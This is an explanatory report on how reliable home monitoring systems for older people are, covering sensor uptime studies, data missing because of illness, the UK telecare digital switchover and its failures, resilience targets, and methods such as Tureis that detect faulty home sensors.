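Studies from 2025 and 2026 measure uptime in different ways. *Feasibility and acceptability of an in-home digital device health and activity assessment* (Mathews, Mulavelil and colleagues, 2025) describes a year-long study that used the same Oregon platform in five homes in South Texas. Across the seven participants, watch data were available on 49 to 98 per cent of days and bed mat data on 44 to 93 per cent. Only two of the four people who chose a pillbox had consistent data, on 60 to 87 per cent of days. The pillbox's plastic lids kept breaking, and the researchers left it out of their next, larger study. They calculated completeness over three periods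 at the start, middle and end of the year, which together cover 165 days, so the figures leave out any outages on the other 200 days.

In *Longitudinal Multimodal Sensing of Physical Activity and Well-Being in Older Adults* (2026), Di Martino, Campana and colleagues followed 66 people with an average age of 73 over 23 months, in three phases. A day of watch data counted only if the watch had recorded at least three-quarters of the expected heart-rate readings between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. More than 80 per cent of participants had both watch and sleep-tracker data on at least 60 per cent of days. When the researchers also required a daily questionnaire and the phone's location and activity data, only 45 to 50 per cent of participants reached that level. As in the six-detector calculation, requiring more sources to work at once lowers uptime, although here both people's habits and faults cause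 gaps.

Those participants were also unusually motivated. They attended exercise classes twice a week, and they produced less data when the classes stopped for the summer. The 13 people who continued from the pilot into the next phase had taken part most reliably, and the researchers excluded four people who dropped out.

The length of the period being counted can change the result even when the data are identical. In *Remote Vital Sign Monitoring in Acutely Unwell Hospital at Home Patients* (2026), Greer, Roman and colleagues monitored patients in Oxford who were receiving hospital-level care at home. Their median age was 77. A chest patch sent heart rate to a tablet, which passed it on over the mobile network. The researchers found a heart rate in 89 per cent of four-hour periods but only 81 per cent of one-hour periods. The percentage would probably be higher still if counted by the day,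 as in the Oregon and Texas studies.

Greer and colleagues counted only data that arrived live, so readings recovered later do not raise the score. This is the right test for spotting a patient who is getting worse, but a study of long-term habits could have used the late data. Patients also had to clip on an oxygen sensor themselves at intervals, and only 58 per cent of the 12-hour daytime periods contained even one reading from it.

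The highest figure comes from a place with no older residents. *An On-Device Edge AI Agent for Reference-Free Self-Diagnosis of Low-Cost Multi-Pollutant Sensors* (2026) describes an air-quality monitor that ran at one indoor site in Beijing for 30 days and recorded about 99.9 per cent of the expected measurements. The researchers then converted the data to one reading a minute with no gaps, so the converted data do not show that some measurements were missing.

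*Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Sensors for Detecting Severe Deviations* (2025) covers 20 patients with a median age of 83 in a transitional care facility. It reports 1,565 hours of monitoring out of 1,920 scheduled, or 82 per cent. Nine patients stopped using the oxygen sensor, the blood-pressure device or both because the devices were uncomfortable or got in the way during exercise.

| Source | Figure | What counts as success | What the figure leaves out or hides |
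|---|---|---|---|
| Au-Yeung and colleagues | 89.5% (motion and contact sensors) | A day with data | Outages of a few hours |
| Mora and colleagues | 91.7% | A sensor-day with no missed transmission | Data that arrived late still count against the sensor |
| Farina and colleagues, on one study | 96.2% | Data transmitted, out of data collected | Anything the sensor failed to collect |
| Mathews and colleagues | 49–98% (watch) | A day with data | About 200 days of the year |
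| Di Martino and colleagues | Over 80% of people | Watch and sleep data on at least 60% of days | People who dropped out |
| Greer and colleagues | 89% | A four-hour period with a live heart rate | People who withdrew at once |
| *Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Sensors for Detecting Severe Deviations* | 82% | An hour of monitoring, out of those scheduled | The loss of one device while another was recording |

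The studies also treat the end of monitoring differently. In the care facility, every patient had 96 scheduled hours, and any hour without monitoring lowered the score. In Oxford, the count for each patient ended at the last heart rate received, at discharge or after seven days, whichever came first. If a patch had stopped for good on the fourth day, the calculation would have left out the remaining days instead of counting them as lost.

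Withdrawals cause a similar problem. In *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place* (2026), Fritz reports on sensors in the homes of 48 people on low incomes in the north-western United States. Of the 63 people who agreed to take part, 14 withdrew before installation and one afterwards. Two others stopped after four and five months, but Fritz kept them in the sample because they had completed at least two-thirds of the planned six months. The system collected 37 million readings, but calculating uptime would also require the number of readings that the sensors should have sent.

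### Data that go missing because of illness

Some data go missing because the resident's health has changed, rather than for an unrelated reason such as a flat battery. During a hospital stay, the motion detectors at home record nobody. A person who feels too unwell to get dressed may leave her watch on the bedside table. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself. Such gaps can distort a model of someone's routine.

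Suppose a woman walks 4,000 steps on an ordinary day and 500 on a bad day, when she does not wear her watch. Over several months, her bad days increase from two a month to ten, so her true average falls by a quarter, from about 3,770 steps a day to 2,830. If the model ignores days without data, her measured average stays at 4,000, and the only sign of trouble is that she wears the watch less often. If the model instead counts missing days as zero steps, it detects a decline, but it would also detect one if she had only lost the charger.

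Farina and colleagues cite a study in which people with dementia were more likely to take off their wearable when they were most agitated, which was when the researchers most needed the data. In the Oregon study, the person with the most severe apathy, depression and anxiety was the only one who missed any weekly questionnaires. He also refused the bed mat because he found it too intrusive, so the researchers had no sleep data for him.

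However, the same man had watch data on every day of the study. The three watch wearers with mild cognitive impairment had data on 93 per cent of days and the four with normal cognition on 94 per cent, so this small group showed no sign that memory problems led people to forget the watch. In Oxford the more active patients had more gaps in their data, probably because they walked out of range of the tablet. Their records may therefore contain too few readings from when they were moving about.

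A gap in sensor data can trigger an alert in the method Mora and colleagues use to track toilet visits. Their program fits a statistical model to the last 30 daily counts, with one term for a gradual trend and another for a sudden change in roughly the last five days. If either term is statistically significant, the system can notify care staff. For a man who normally goes to the toilet six times a day, the model predicts a day with no visits about once in 400 days. If he spends five days in hospital, or his toilet sensor is broken for five days, and the system stores those days as zeros, the model will find a sudden drop. Leaving out the five days avoids a false alert when the sensor is broken but also hides a hospital stay, so the system needs a way to distinguish the two.

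Fritz's system has a similar weakness. One of its alerts is for someone who has not used the door for 48 hours, and a door sensor with a flat battery could trigger it. Community health workers and nurses contacted participants 1,060 times in response to alerts. A call like this can show whether the problem is with the person or the sensor, but it takes staff time.

Some of this information can be collected automatically. In the Oregon homes, the motion sensors, contact sensors and pillboxes sent a signal every day, whether or not anyone had used them. If a pillbox sent its signal but recorded no doses, the researchers knew it was working and could conclude that nobody had opened it. The watches and bed mats sent no daily signal, so when their data were missing, the researchers often could not tell whether the person had stopped using the device or it had broken.

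The pattern of missing data can also suggest why it is missing. *The value of Continuous Remote Monitoring in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), a study of 213 people who wore a patch after weight-loss surgery, found that 49 per cent of heart-rate measurements were missing. In 38 per cent of all measurements, heart rate, breathing, activity and posture were missing together, which suggests that the connection had failed rather than the heart-rate sensor.

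Other reasons for missing data can be learned only by asking people. The Texas study's weekly questionnaire asked about visitors, changes in routine and long absences from home, and participants completed between 74 and 97 per cent of the questionnaires. Au-Yeung and colleagues recommend statistical methods that can cope with missing data, such as mixed-effects models, which estimate each person's own pattern alongside that of the group. But in their usual form, these models work properly only if the collected data can account for the gaps. If a woman takes off her watch whenever she feels ill, the models cannot reliably estimate the missing readings unless something else in the home recorded that she was ill.

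## What happens when the phone line, internet, power or cloud service fails?

A failed hub cuts off one home, but a fault in a system that many homes share can cut off thousands at once. Britain is the main example, because its phone companies are closing the analogue telephone network that most alarms for older people depend on. The UK government puts the number of telecare users at more than two million. The typical device is a pendant with a button and no AI, but a fall detector that reports to a monitoring centre needs the same lines, power and staff, so it is vulnerable to the same failures.

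### How an alarm reaches the monitoring centre

According to the *Digital Social Alarm Protocol Guidance* from the TEC Services Association (TSA), the British telecare trade body, when someone presses a pendant, a base unit in the home sends the monitoring centre a message with the type of alarm, its location and its status. The unit then opens a voice call so that an operator can speak to the resident. Older units send the message as audible tones. A digital line carries sound as packets of data, which can make the tones less reliable, so an old alarm may fail on a new line that works well for conversation.

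Power is the other difficulty. The telephone exchange supplies the electricity for an analogue line, so the line keeps working when the house has none. A digital line usually ends at a broadband router that plugs into the wall. TSA gives these backup times for each part of the route:

| Part | Backup power |
|---|---|
| Alarm base unit | At least 24 hours |
| Broadband router | None as standard; up to 1 hour for some vulnerable customers |
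| Street cabinet, on lines that are not full fibre | 4 hours |
| Telephone exchange | 7 days, from a diesel generator |

In a power cut, an alarm stays connected only while every device that carries its signal has power. An alarm that relies on home broadband alone loses contact as soon as the mains fails, or an hour later if the router has a backup battery. Age UK advertises a fall alarm whose base unit runs for about 40 hours on its battery, but this helps only if the unit can connect without the router, for example through a SIM card on the mobile network.

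Analogue alarms could fail in power cuts too, as one man in Fleming and Brayne's study found. But on a digital line without backup, an alarm stops working immediately rather than after many hours. A power cut also puts out the lights, which probably makes a fall more likely.

British rules give limited protection. Phone companies must provide at least one hour of access to the emergency services during a power cut, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine companies that break its rules up to 10 per cent of their relevant turnover. The one-hour minimum covers calls to the emergency services, but most pendants call a monitoring centre. In the UK government's *Public Switched Telephone Network charter*, phone companies promise to provide more than one hour where they supply batteries, but the charter doesn't specify how much more.

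### Virgin Media's disconnections

In the most serious documented failure of the switchover, the phone company itself cut off the lines. Ofcom (2025) fined Virgin Media £23.8 million on 1 December 2025 for its treatment of telecare customers between August 2022 and December 2023. The fine would have been £34 million, but the company received a 30 per cent discount for admitting its failings and settling.

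Ofcom found that Virgin Media had not properly identified and recorded which customers used telecare, so some went through the move without the extra help they should have had. The company also disconnected telecare customers who did not respond to its attempts to move them, although it knew the risks. While a customer's line was off, their alarm could not reach the monitoring centre. Ofcom concluded that this had put thousands of vulnerable people at direct risk of harm.

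Disconnection may prompt a healthy customer to ring up and complain, but it is a dangerous way to reach someone who has not answered because she is ill, confused or in hospital. Her silence is weak evidence that she does not need the line, and she may be among those who need it most.

Ofcom opened its investigation after Virgin Media reported several serious incidents to it in November and December 2023. The BBC's *Virgin Media fined £24m for leaving vulnerable customers 'at risk of harm'* notes that neither the company nor the regulator has said exactly how many people were affected or for how long. Without those figures, it is impossible to calculate how long alarms were disconnected in total, or to compare the disconnections with the equipment faults that researchers have counted in homes. The company told the BBC that most of its moves to digital lines had gone without problems.

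Virgin Media stopped moving customers off the analogue network in December 2023. Its staff searched customer records by hand, identified 42,991 telecare users and contacted them to offer support. This figure is not the number of telecare users it had disconnected. The company now keeps trying to reach telecare customers who do not respond instead of cutting them off. It is also working with local councils on what to do about anyone still out of reach when the analogue network closes.

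### BT and the remaining lines

A phone company can protect telecare users only if it knows who they are. The alarm provider or the council often has that information, but sharing it requires an agreement. In its checklist for phone companies, the UK government says officials will approach councils that do not cooperate and will ask the data-protection regulator for assurances that signing such agreements is appropriate.

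The charter says that no telecare user will move to a digital line until the phone company, the customer or the telecare company has confirmed that a working alarm is in place. The customer's confirmation alone is enough, but some customers may not know whether their pendant will work on a digital line. The UK government agreed a stronger safeguard with the industry in November 2024. According to the government's announcement, companies must offer vulnerable customers an engineer's visit to test the alarm after the move.

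In February 2026, Ofcom raised concerns about a campaign in which BT phoned customers to help them switch. *Ofcom secure BT changes to protect vulnerable UK users* (Jackson, 2026) reports that BT's staff could wrongly record whether someone had telecare. If an alarm stopped working after the switch, BT might restore the service late or handle the case inconsistently. By September, BT had agreed to add system alerts and staff training, check telecare customers again after they switch, and act sooner when their line has a fault. Ofcom then closed the case. BT had already made most of the changes, and the rest were due by the end of November 2026.

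BT has tried a milder way to get the attention of customers who ignore its messages. Telecompaper's *BT says over 95% of customers have migrated to digital landlines* describes a trial in which BT temporarily paused the broadband, but not the landlines, of a small group who had not answered letters, emails, calls and texts over two years. BT is now expanding the trial. Leaving the landline on protects someone with an analogue pendant, but not someone whose motion sensors or fall detector send readings over broadband. For that customer, a pause has the same effect as Virgin Media's disconnections, so BT would need to ask about internet-connected monitors as well as pendants.

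The UK's analogue phone network is due to close on 31 January 2027. Jackson (2026), in *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off*, reported that in late September just under 1.5 million lines had still to move. The figure was down to a million by 2 November, according to Euronews' *Alarms and card machines at risk* (2026). At that pace, the last line would move in the second half of January, but the hardest-to-reach customers are likely to move last. Neither figure shows how many of the lines serve a telecare alarm.

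Openreach, the BT company that runs most of the network, will keep household lines that miss the deadline on a temporary emergency voice service, along with any broadband on the same line where technically possible. It will charge phone companies £35 a month or more per line, plus VAT, to encourage them to finish moving the lines. Business lines will not have this protection. That could matter to sheltered housing, where one line may serve a whole building. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Telecare and the digital switchover* (2026) warns that many housing providers still run analogue alarm systems that may become unreliable or stop working when their lines move.

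Phone companies have promised to restore service as a priority if an alarm fails after a move to a digital line. The UK government says this can sometimes mean temporarily putting the customer back on the analogue network. This will not be possible once that network closes, which is a strong reason to test every alarm before then.

### What the guidance asks for

On 8 October 2026 the government published the Department of Health and Social Care's *Digital telecare commissioning guidelines* (2026), with separate documents on personal alarms, monitoring centres and alarms in grouped housing. The guidelines are for councils and other bodies that buy telecare. Their requirements cover compatibility between makes of equipment, connections and resilience, supplier management, cyber security and data protection, and the buyer's access to performance data. This access would help councils with incomplete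 supplier records, such as "Eastvale".

The trade body TSA has published targets for resilience. Sadler (2023), in *The End-to-End Resilience of Technology Enabled Care Solutions*, sets three levels of quality that TSA's auditors can award. He treats fall detectors and pendants as life-critical, and sets looser targets for lifestyle monitoring, which tracks a person's routine. The yearly limits below are for a service with 10,000 users.

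| Target | Compliant | Advanced | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms: total downtime in a year | 48 hours | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Alarms: longest single outage | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Alarms: time for an alert to reach an operator | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Lifestyle monitoring: total downtime in a year | 72 hours | 48 hours | 8 hours |
| Lifestyle monitoring: longest single outage | 4 hours | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |

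The 48 hours correspond to 99.45 per cent availability. Sadler sets a separate limit on the length of any single outage because a long one is more dangerous than several short ones. He cites an estimate that each hour on the floor after a fall adds a day in hospital.

The limits on downtime depend on the size of the service. Sadler's rule of thumb is that the number of users in thousands, multiplied by the hours of downtime a year, should not exceed 480. A service with 160,000 users may therefore be down for only three hours a year. Taken literally, the rule would allow a service with 1,000 users 480 hours, or 20 days. This keeps the expected number of missed emergencies roughly constant across services, which makes sense for a regulator or trade body. However, a resident's own risk depends on how long her alarm is out of service, regardless of how many other customers her provider has.

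Sadler's downtime is the total for six parts of the chain: data storage, computing, the centre's network, its incoming lines, the wider phone and internet networks, and the equipment in the home. The home equipment alone could easily exceed the 48-hour allowance, since the 20 days a year estimated from Choi and colleagues' repair visits would be ten times as long. It is unclear how faults in single homes should count towards a target for a whole service. Someone asked TSA a similar question, whether there was a model for partial outages, such as a fault that affects only one supplier's devices.

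Services also need to know when an alarm has lost its connection. TSA distinguishes between heartbeats and test calls. The alarm sends a heartbeat, which may be every few seconds or minutes, to the platform that manages the devices. This shows that the alarm has power and a connection to that platform, but not that a call would reach the monitoring centre. To check that, the alarm has to make a test call to the centre. Analogue alarms traditionally did so every 28 days, so a fault that began at a random time would go unnoticed for two weeks on average. TSA recommends a daily test for digital alarms, which cuts the average to about 12 hours. The daily test sends only data, so the provider still needs to test the voice connection with the resident once a month.

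For grouped housing, TSA's *Social Alarm systems* recommends these minimum arrangements:

- a heartbeat at least every 20 minutes, with an alert to the monitoring provider after three in a row go missing
- broadband and a 4G mobile connection, one as the main route and the other as backup
- at least two mobile networks with a signal strength above 30 per cent
- eight hours of backup power for the equipment that controls the alarms
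- repair of a fault within an hour
- an uptime target, measured every month

Measuring downtime monthly makes the target stricter. Forty-eight hours a year is about four hours a month, so a service that was down for 20 hours in January would miss the target even if it had no other downtime that year.

The heartbeat rule is slow compared with Sadler's limits. If both connections fail, the third missing heartbeat comes 40 to 60 minutes later. If the repair then takes the full hour, the outage could last nearly two hours, but the limit for a single outage is 60 minutes. Sending a heartbeat every two minutes, with the same three-miss rule, would trigger the alert within six minutes.

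### Why two connections can fail together

A backup connection helps only if it works when the main one fails. Suppose broadband and a mobile connection are each down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their faults are unrelated, both are down 0.01 per cent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

If a tenth of each connection's downtime comes from events that take out both, those shared events last nearly nine hours a year. Separate faults that happen to overlap bring the total time without any connection to about nine and a half hours, more than ten times the earlier figure. Engineers call the shared events common-cause failures. A better mobile contract would barely reduce the total, because shared events cause almost all of it.

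A power cut is the obvious shared cause of failure. The woman who fell in her bathroom at three in the morning would have had no working radar, hub or router if the electricity in her street had failed at two. A SIM card would not have helped a hub without power. With batteries for the radar and the hub, the alert could have gone out over the mobile network, provided that the nearest mast was still running. If the same power cut had reached the mast and its backup had run out, both routes would have failed.

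Battery size is a practical limit. A hub and router that together use 15 watts need 360 watt-hours to run for 24 hours, the minimum backup time for an alarm's base unit. That is several times the capacity of a laptop battery. Backing up only the essential parts, such as one sensor, a low-power hub and a mobile connection, is cheaper.

Connections may also share less obvious parts. TSA warns that an alarm with a single SIM card and one route to the monitoring centre is more likely to fail than one with several. A roaming SIM can use the masts of several networks, which helps when a signal is weak or a mast breaks. But it still belongs to one operator, and a fault in that operator's central systems could disable it everywhere. Two SIM cards from different operators avoid that problem, but both may rely on the same mast site or power supply.

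A backup connection can also fail long before anyone needs it. Many telecare devices have 2G or 3G modems, sometimes as a backup for the landline, and British operators have been closing their 3G networks. If an operator closes the network that a backup uses, the alarm still works over the main line, so the service may not notice the loss unless it also tests the backup. TSA's minimum is a daily test of the main route only, but it recommends testing the backup too where possible.

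When a large outage ends, thousands of alarms may try to reconnect in the same second and overload the monitoring centre. Sadler therefore suggests that devices wait a random interval before reconnecting.

### Remote servers and hosted AI

An AI monitor that sends its readings to a hosted model depends on one more organisation than a pendant does. A power cut in a data centre hundreds of miles away can stop it from recognising a fall, even if the home's broadband is working. TSA recommends that monitoring centres spread their traffic over several servers and that an alarm try another server if one fails to respond. A monitor can switch between models in the same way, but two models that run in one cloud company's data centre can fail together.

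Sadler's targets do not fully cover this risk, because TSA will consider exemptions for national failures of communications or cloud services. If a cloud failure cut off every home for a day and TSA granted an exemption, a service could still earn the "outstanding" rating, which allows at most two hours' downtime a year. An exemption may be fair to a supplier who could not have prevented the failure, but a family would want to see the total downtime, including exempted failures. The supplier also chose to depend on one cloud company, and Sadler's design principles advise against avoidable single points of failure.

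His limit on the time an alert takes also starts too late for automatic detection. It covers the time from when the user activates the alarm to when the alert appears in front of an operator, which is nearly the whole delay with a pendant. With a fall detector, the software first has to decide that a fall has happened. If a hosted model slows down, as Junca and Junca's did, that decision could take minutes and the alert could still meet the five-second target. A fair test of these systems would measure the time from the fall.

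A hub that processes the readings in the home doesn't depend on a remote model, so it can keep detecting falls when the internet is down. It can also sound a loudspeaker or ring a neighbour over the mobile network. It sends much less data, because it needs to send only a short message, while a hosted model needs a video clip. The short message is more likely to get through on a weak signal.

Local processing makes the hub more important, so its crashes and flat batteries do more harm. The hub is also a small computer, which limits the size of the model, and a small model may raise more false alarms, as Junca and Junca's did. Hubs could still fail together, because TSA's guidance describes platforms that can reconfigure alarms remotely, and a faulty update could disable every hub of one make at the same time. A supplier can reduce this risk by updating a few homes first and waiting before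 updating the rest.

Many designs could combine a hosted model with a local one, which the hub would use whenever the hosted model doesn't answer within a set time, say 20 seconds. It is reasonable to accept more false alarms during an outage to keep the alarm working, as long as staff know the system has switched to the local model. For routine tracking, the hub needs only enough storage to hold the readings until the connection returns.

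### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. A fall detector counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside assessor. These duties did not yet apply to such devices in December 2026. The Act's original timetable starts them on 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028. They may not apply at all to an alarm sold without medical claims.

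In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's *Design Considerations for Devices Intended for Home Use* (2014) advises makers of medical devices to plan for power cuts, radio interference and users without medical training. The guidance is not binding.

In Britain, the strongest legal duties on outages fall on phone companies, as the Virgin Media fine shows. The health department's guidelines and TSA's targets are mainly for buyers and suppliers of telecare. Their figures become enforceable against a supplier when a council writes them into its contract, which needs to specify whether downtime includes failures of the equipment in the home, the hosted model and any national cloud service.

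## Can a system notice that one of its own sensors has failed?

If the motion detector in a woman's bathroom has reported nothing since yesterday morning, its battery may be flat, she may be staying with her daughter, or she may be lying on the bedroom floor after a fall. A flat battery needs a technician, a fall needs an ambulance and a family visit needs nothing, but in all three cases the hub receives no signal from the detector.

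*The TECH@HOME study*, the protocol for a trial of a monitoring kit for people with dementia, includes a rule with this ambiguity. The kit texts or phones a carer if a motion detector indicates that the person "never goes to the bathroom in 24 h". In the Virginia homes, Hnat and colleagues waited 36 hours before they counted a silent motion detector as failed. A system that used both rules would report missing bathroom visits 12 hours before it listed the detector as possibly faulty.

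Regular status messages from a sensor, called heartbeats, help a system tell a dead battery from a lack of activity, because they stop when the battery dies. They do not help when a motion detector has power but a wardrobe blocks its view, or when a sensor keeps sending wrong values on schedule.

### Six kinds of fault

*Tureis* (Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari, 2026) sorts sensor faults into six types. A fail-stop fault silences the sensor, while the other five leave it sending wrong values. In the table below, x(k) is the correct reading at time step k, y(k) is the reading the sensor sends, and s is the step at which the fault begins.

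| Fault | What the sensor sends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop | Nothing from step s onwards | A motion detector's battery runs out |
| Outlier | y(k) = o at a single step, where o lies outside the expected range | A bed mat reports one pulse of 250 among readings of about 60 |
| Spike | y(k) = x(k) + δ(k) for a short run of steps, where δ(k) is a sudden, large change | A bathroom thermometer jumps from 21 to 45 degrees for three minutes |
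| Stuck-at | y(k) = c, the same value for longer than expected | A door contact reports "open" all day because its magnet has come off |
| High noise | y(k) = x(k) + ε(k), where ε(k) fluctuates widely | A bed mat's pulse reading swings between 40 and 120 while the sleeper's pulse stays near 60 |
| Drift | y(k) = x(k) + d(k − s), where d grows steadily | A fridge thermometer reads a little higher each week |

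The electricity meter that repeated its last good reading in the Virginia homes had a stuck-at fault. Stuck-at faults are hard to spot when the repeated value is plausible.

The formulas suit sensors that measure a quantity, such as temperature or pulse. A motion detector or door contact reports only on or off, so it can stop reporting or get stuck but cannot meaningfully drift. *A Systematic Survey on Sensor Failure Detection and Fault-Tolerance* (ElHady and Provost, 2018) describes the faults that on-off sensors develop. Sunlight sets off motion detectors, and a draught or a pet can close a door and create a false event. Furniture blocks a detector's view, and people put sensors back in the wrong place.

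### The first ten years of research

Engineers had ways to find a faulty temperature sensor in a large network, mostly by comparing it with identical sensors nearby. ElHady and Provost explain that these methods do not suit a home, where the sensors differ from one another and report only when something happens. Their survey covers 30 papers from 2008 to 2017 on homes with on-off sensors.

One of the better-tested systems, FailureSense, checks the readings of motion detectors against the use of electrical appliances. If someone switches on the kettle, the kitchen detector should have registered movement shortly before. In recordings from three real homes, FailureSense found about 93 per cent of the detectors that had gone silent, and about 83 per cent of its alerts were correct. But it typically took 22 hours to find a fault. It also worked poorly for detectors with no appliance nearby, and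 it relied on people walking up to an appliance to turn it on.

Another system, SMART, trains one activity-recognition model for each sensor, leaving that sensor out. If the model without the fridge contact sensor starts to do better than expected relative to the model that uses every sensor, the fridge sensor is probably sending wrong values. SMART identified such faults with 85 per cent accuracy, but each extra sensor in the home adds another model to train.

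In a doctoral thesis, Danancher tried to adapt fault-detection methods from industry to a flat with one resident. In three fault scenarios, the methods could neither detect the faults nor identify the sensor responsible. He concluded that homes need their own methods. A resident can turn back halfway down the hall, so their movements do not follow a known sequence as a factory machine's do.

In their survey, ElHady and Provost found no public recording in which anyone had marked the faulty sensor data. Researchers therefore added faults by hand to ordinary recordings, a technique called fault injection. Most assumed that only one sensor would fail at a time, and none of the detection programs had run live in a home. The survey also left open whether any program could tell a failed sensor from a change in the resident's behaviour.

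### Using one sensor to check another

Most of the promising methods rely on certain sensors usually firing together. Someone who walks from the bedroom to the bathroom at night sets off the bedroom, hall and bathroom detectors in turn. If the hall detector fires night after night and the bathroom detector never follows, the bathroom detector has probably failed.

*Sensor Failure Detection in Ambient Assisted Living Using Association Rule Mining* (ElHady, Jonas and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that detects faulty sensors with a technique supermarkets use to find products that customers buy together. The program searches past data for rules of the form "if A and B are on, C is on within 30 seconds", and keeps a rule only if C follows in at least 60 per cent of cases. It measures how often a rule occurs relative to the rule's least-used sensor, so that it can also find rules for rarely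 used rooms such as a study. Each sensor starts with a health score of 1, which the program updates whenever a rule holds or fails. When the score drops below about 0.36, the program reports the sensor as faulty.

The researchers tested the program on six months of recordings from 34 motion and door sensors in the home of an older person who lived alone. The program learned its rules from half the data, and the researchers injected faults into the other half. After a sensor went silent, the program named the right one in an average of 91 per cent of the time windows that followed. It was less reliable at finding sensors that had been moved.

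The program took two to seven hours to make its first correct report of a failure in 13 of the sensors, half a day to two days for another 11, and at least five days for the remaining four. Its speed depended on how often the resident used the part of the home that the sensor covered. If a sensor fails just as she goes to bed, for example, the program can't identify the fault before morning.

The program could check only 28 of the 34 sensors, because no reliable rule predicted the other six. For two motion detectors, every rule involved the contact on the kitchen back door. That contact sent nothing for the first four weeks of the test data, so the program could not check either detector during that time. This is a drawback of small kits. Moon and colleagues' smallest version, with three motion detectors and one door contact, is easier to maintain but has few pairs of sensors that fire together.

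Cross-checking helps with the silent bathroom detector when somebody is moving about elsewhere in the home. If the kitchen and hall detectors register movement all day, the resident is up and the bathroom detector has most likely failed. If the whole home is silent, there is no other activity to check against. A front door that opened just before the silence suggests that the resident has gone out, but a carer leaving after a visit opens the same door, so a resident who falls ten minutes later would produce the same record as one who went on holiday.

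DICE, a well-known method of this kind, also uses the order of events. *Detecting and Identifying Faulty IoT Devices in Smart Home with Context Extraction* (Jiwon Choi, 2018) explains that DICE first calculates which sensors react together and how likely one group of active sensors is to follow another. While running, it looks for a sensor missing from its usual group and for a sequence that should not occur, such as bedroom to garden with nothing in between. ElHady and colleagues object that DICE treats sensors as related even if they fired together only once.

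Sensor faults are harder to detect in homes with several residents. *Precise Correlation Extraction for IoT Fault Detection With Concurrent Activities* points out that when one person cooks while another showers, unrelated sensors react within the same few seconds. Methods that rely on a time window then learn false connections and fail to detect a faulty device. Couples are common among older people, but research on unusual behaviour at home mostly assumes a single occupant. *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning* (2026) cites a survey that covered 46 health-monitoring studies and found no clinical study with ambient sensors validated in a realistic shared home.

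### How Tureis works

Borhani and colleagues designed Tureis for homes with several residents and several simultaneous faults, and made it small enough to run on a hub. It first reduces each sensor's readings to a few bits per minute. An on-off sensor gets two bits, which show whether its activity was absent, low, medium or high by that sensor's own standards. A sensor that measures a quantity gets two more bits, one for minutes when the readings vary more than usual and one for minutes with an unusually large jump. Six motion detectors therefore produce 12 bits a minute.

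The model reads sensor data in five-minute windows, each starting one minute after the last. The researchers compared how often related pairs of sensors, such as two in the same room, and unrelated pairs were active together. They chose five minutes because the difference was greatest at that length. Longer windows mixed in unrelated events.

Tureis uses a small transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, with about 53,000 adjustable numbers. During training, all five minutes of data from a random set of sensors are hidden, and the model has to reconstruct them from the remaining sensors. With the bathroom detector hidden, for example, movement in the hall and a change in the bathroom's humidity would suggest activity in the bathroom. Nobody has to label the data. Most sensors are idle in any given minute, so a model could do well by always predicting no activity.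 To prevent this, the training gives extra weight to the rarer activations.

In use, the program compares the model's output with what the sensors actually sent. For each bit, it calculates

error = −ln(probability that the model gave to the value received)

If the model gave the received value a probability of 90 per cent, the error is about 0.1. If it gave 10 per cent, the error is about 2.3. The program averages these errors over the sensor's bits and the five minutes, and then smooths the result:

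smoothed error = α × latest error + (1 − α) × previous smoothed error

Borhani and colleagues set α to about 0.13, so that an error loses half its weight every five minutes. A single minute of unusual readings moves the smoothed error only slightly, while a persistent fault raises it within minutes.

Each sensor's threshold is the largest unsmoothed error it produced during a fault-free trial period. When a sensor's smoothed error exceeds its threshold, Tureis reports the sensor as faulty and hides its data from the model. The model has already learned to work with hidden sensors, so it needs no retraining. Hiding the data also stops it from distorting the reconstruction of the other sensors, so Tureis can detect a second or third fault. The method has no step for readmitting a sensor that recovers, so a healthy sensor hidden after a brief spike would stay hidden until somebody intervened.

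### What the test found

The researchers used public recordings from five homes with one, one, two, four and nine residents and between 14 and 112 sensors. From each home they took 500 hours for training, the next 100 for setting thresholds and the next 180 for testing, about a month in all. They cut the 180 hours into 30 six-hour segments and copied each one. They left the originals unchanged and added one fault to each copy, of a random type, in a random sensor, at a random time. In a second round, they added up to five simultaneous faults to a copy, most often two to four.

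Of the three methods compared with Tureis, the strongest was ThingsDND, an earlier method by Borhani. The table shows the gains in average F1 score for identifying the right sensor.

| Rival | How it works | Tureis's gain, one fault | Tureis's gain, up to five faults | Time Tureis took to find the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThingsDND | A neural network predicts the readings, and wrong predictions raise a sensor's fault score | 7.6% | 17.6% | About 11 times shorter |
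| DICE | Checks learned groups and sequences of sensors | 25.0% | 35.4% | About 11 times shorter |
| Anomaly Transformer | A general method for finding anomalies in continuous measurements | 21.0% | Cannot name several sensors | About 3 times longer |

With one faulty sensor, ThingsDND was slightly better than Tureis at identifying the sensor in the four-person home and at detecting that something was wrong in the nine-person home. With several faulty sensors, Tureis performed best in all five homes. Part of that lead comes from testing DICE and ThingsDND on a task they weren't designed for, since both assume that only one sensor is faulty at a time. But the researchers also adjusted both to the number of faulty sensors, which nobody would know in a real home.

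Tureis also needs little computing power. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a pocket-sized computer, training took a little over an hour per home. The model then took about 1.5 milliseconds to process a minute of data, or 4 milliseconds when several sensors had failed, and used about 440 megabytes of memory. A hub could therefore check its own sensors without an internet connection.

Tureis found every case of drift and high noise and identified the faulty sensor each time. It did slightly less well on outliers, which affect only a few minutes. Stuck-at and fail-stop faults were harder, and spikes were hardest. Borhani and colleagues think spikes were hardest because a spike often consists of one sharp change followed by steady readings, which the model reconstructs fairly well.

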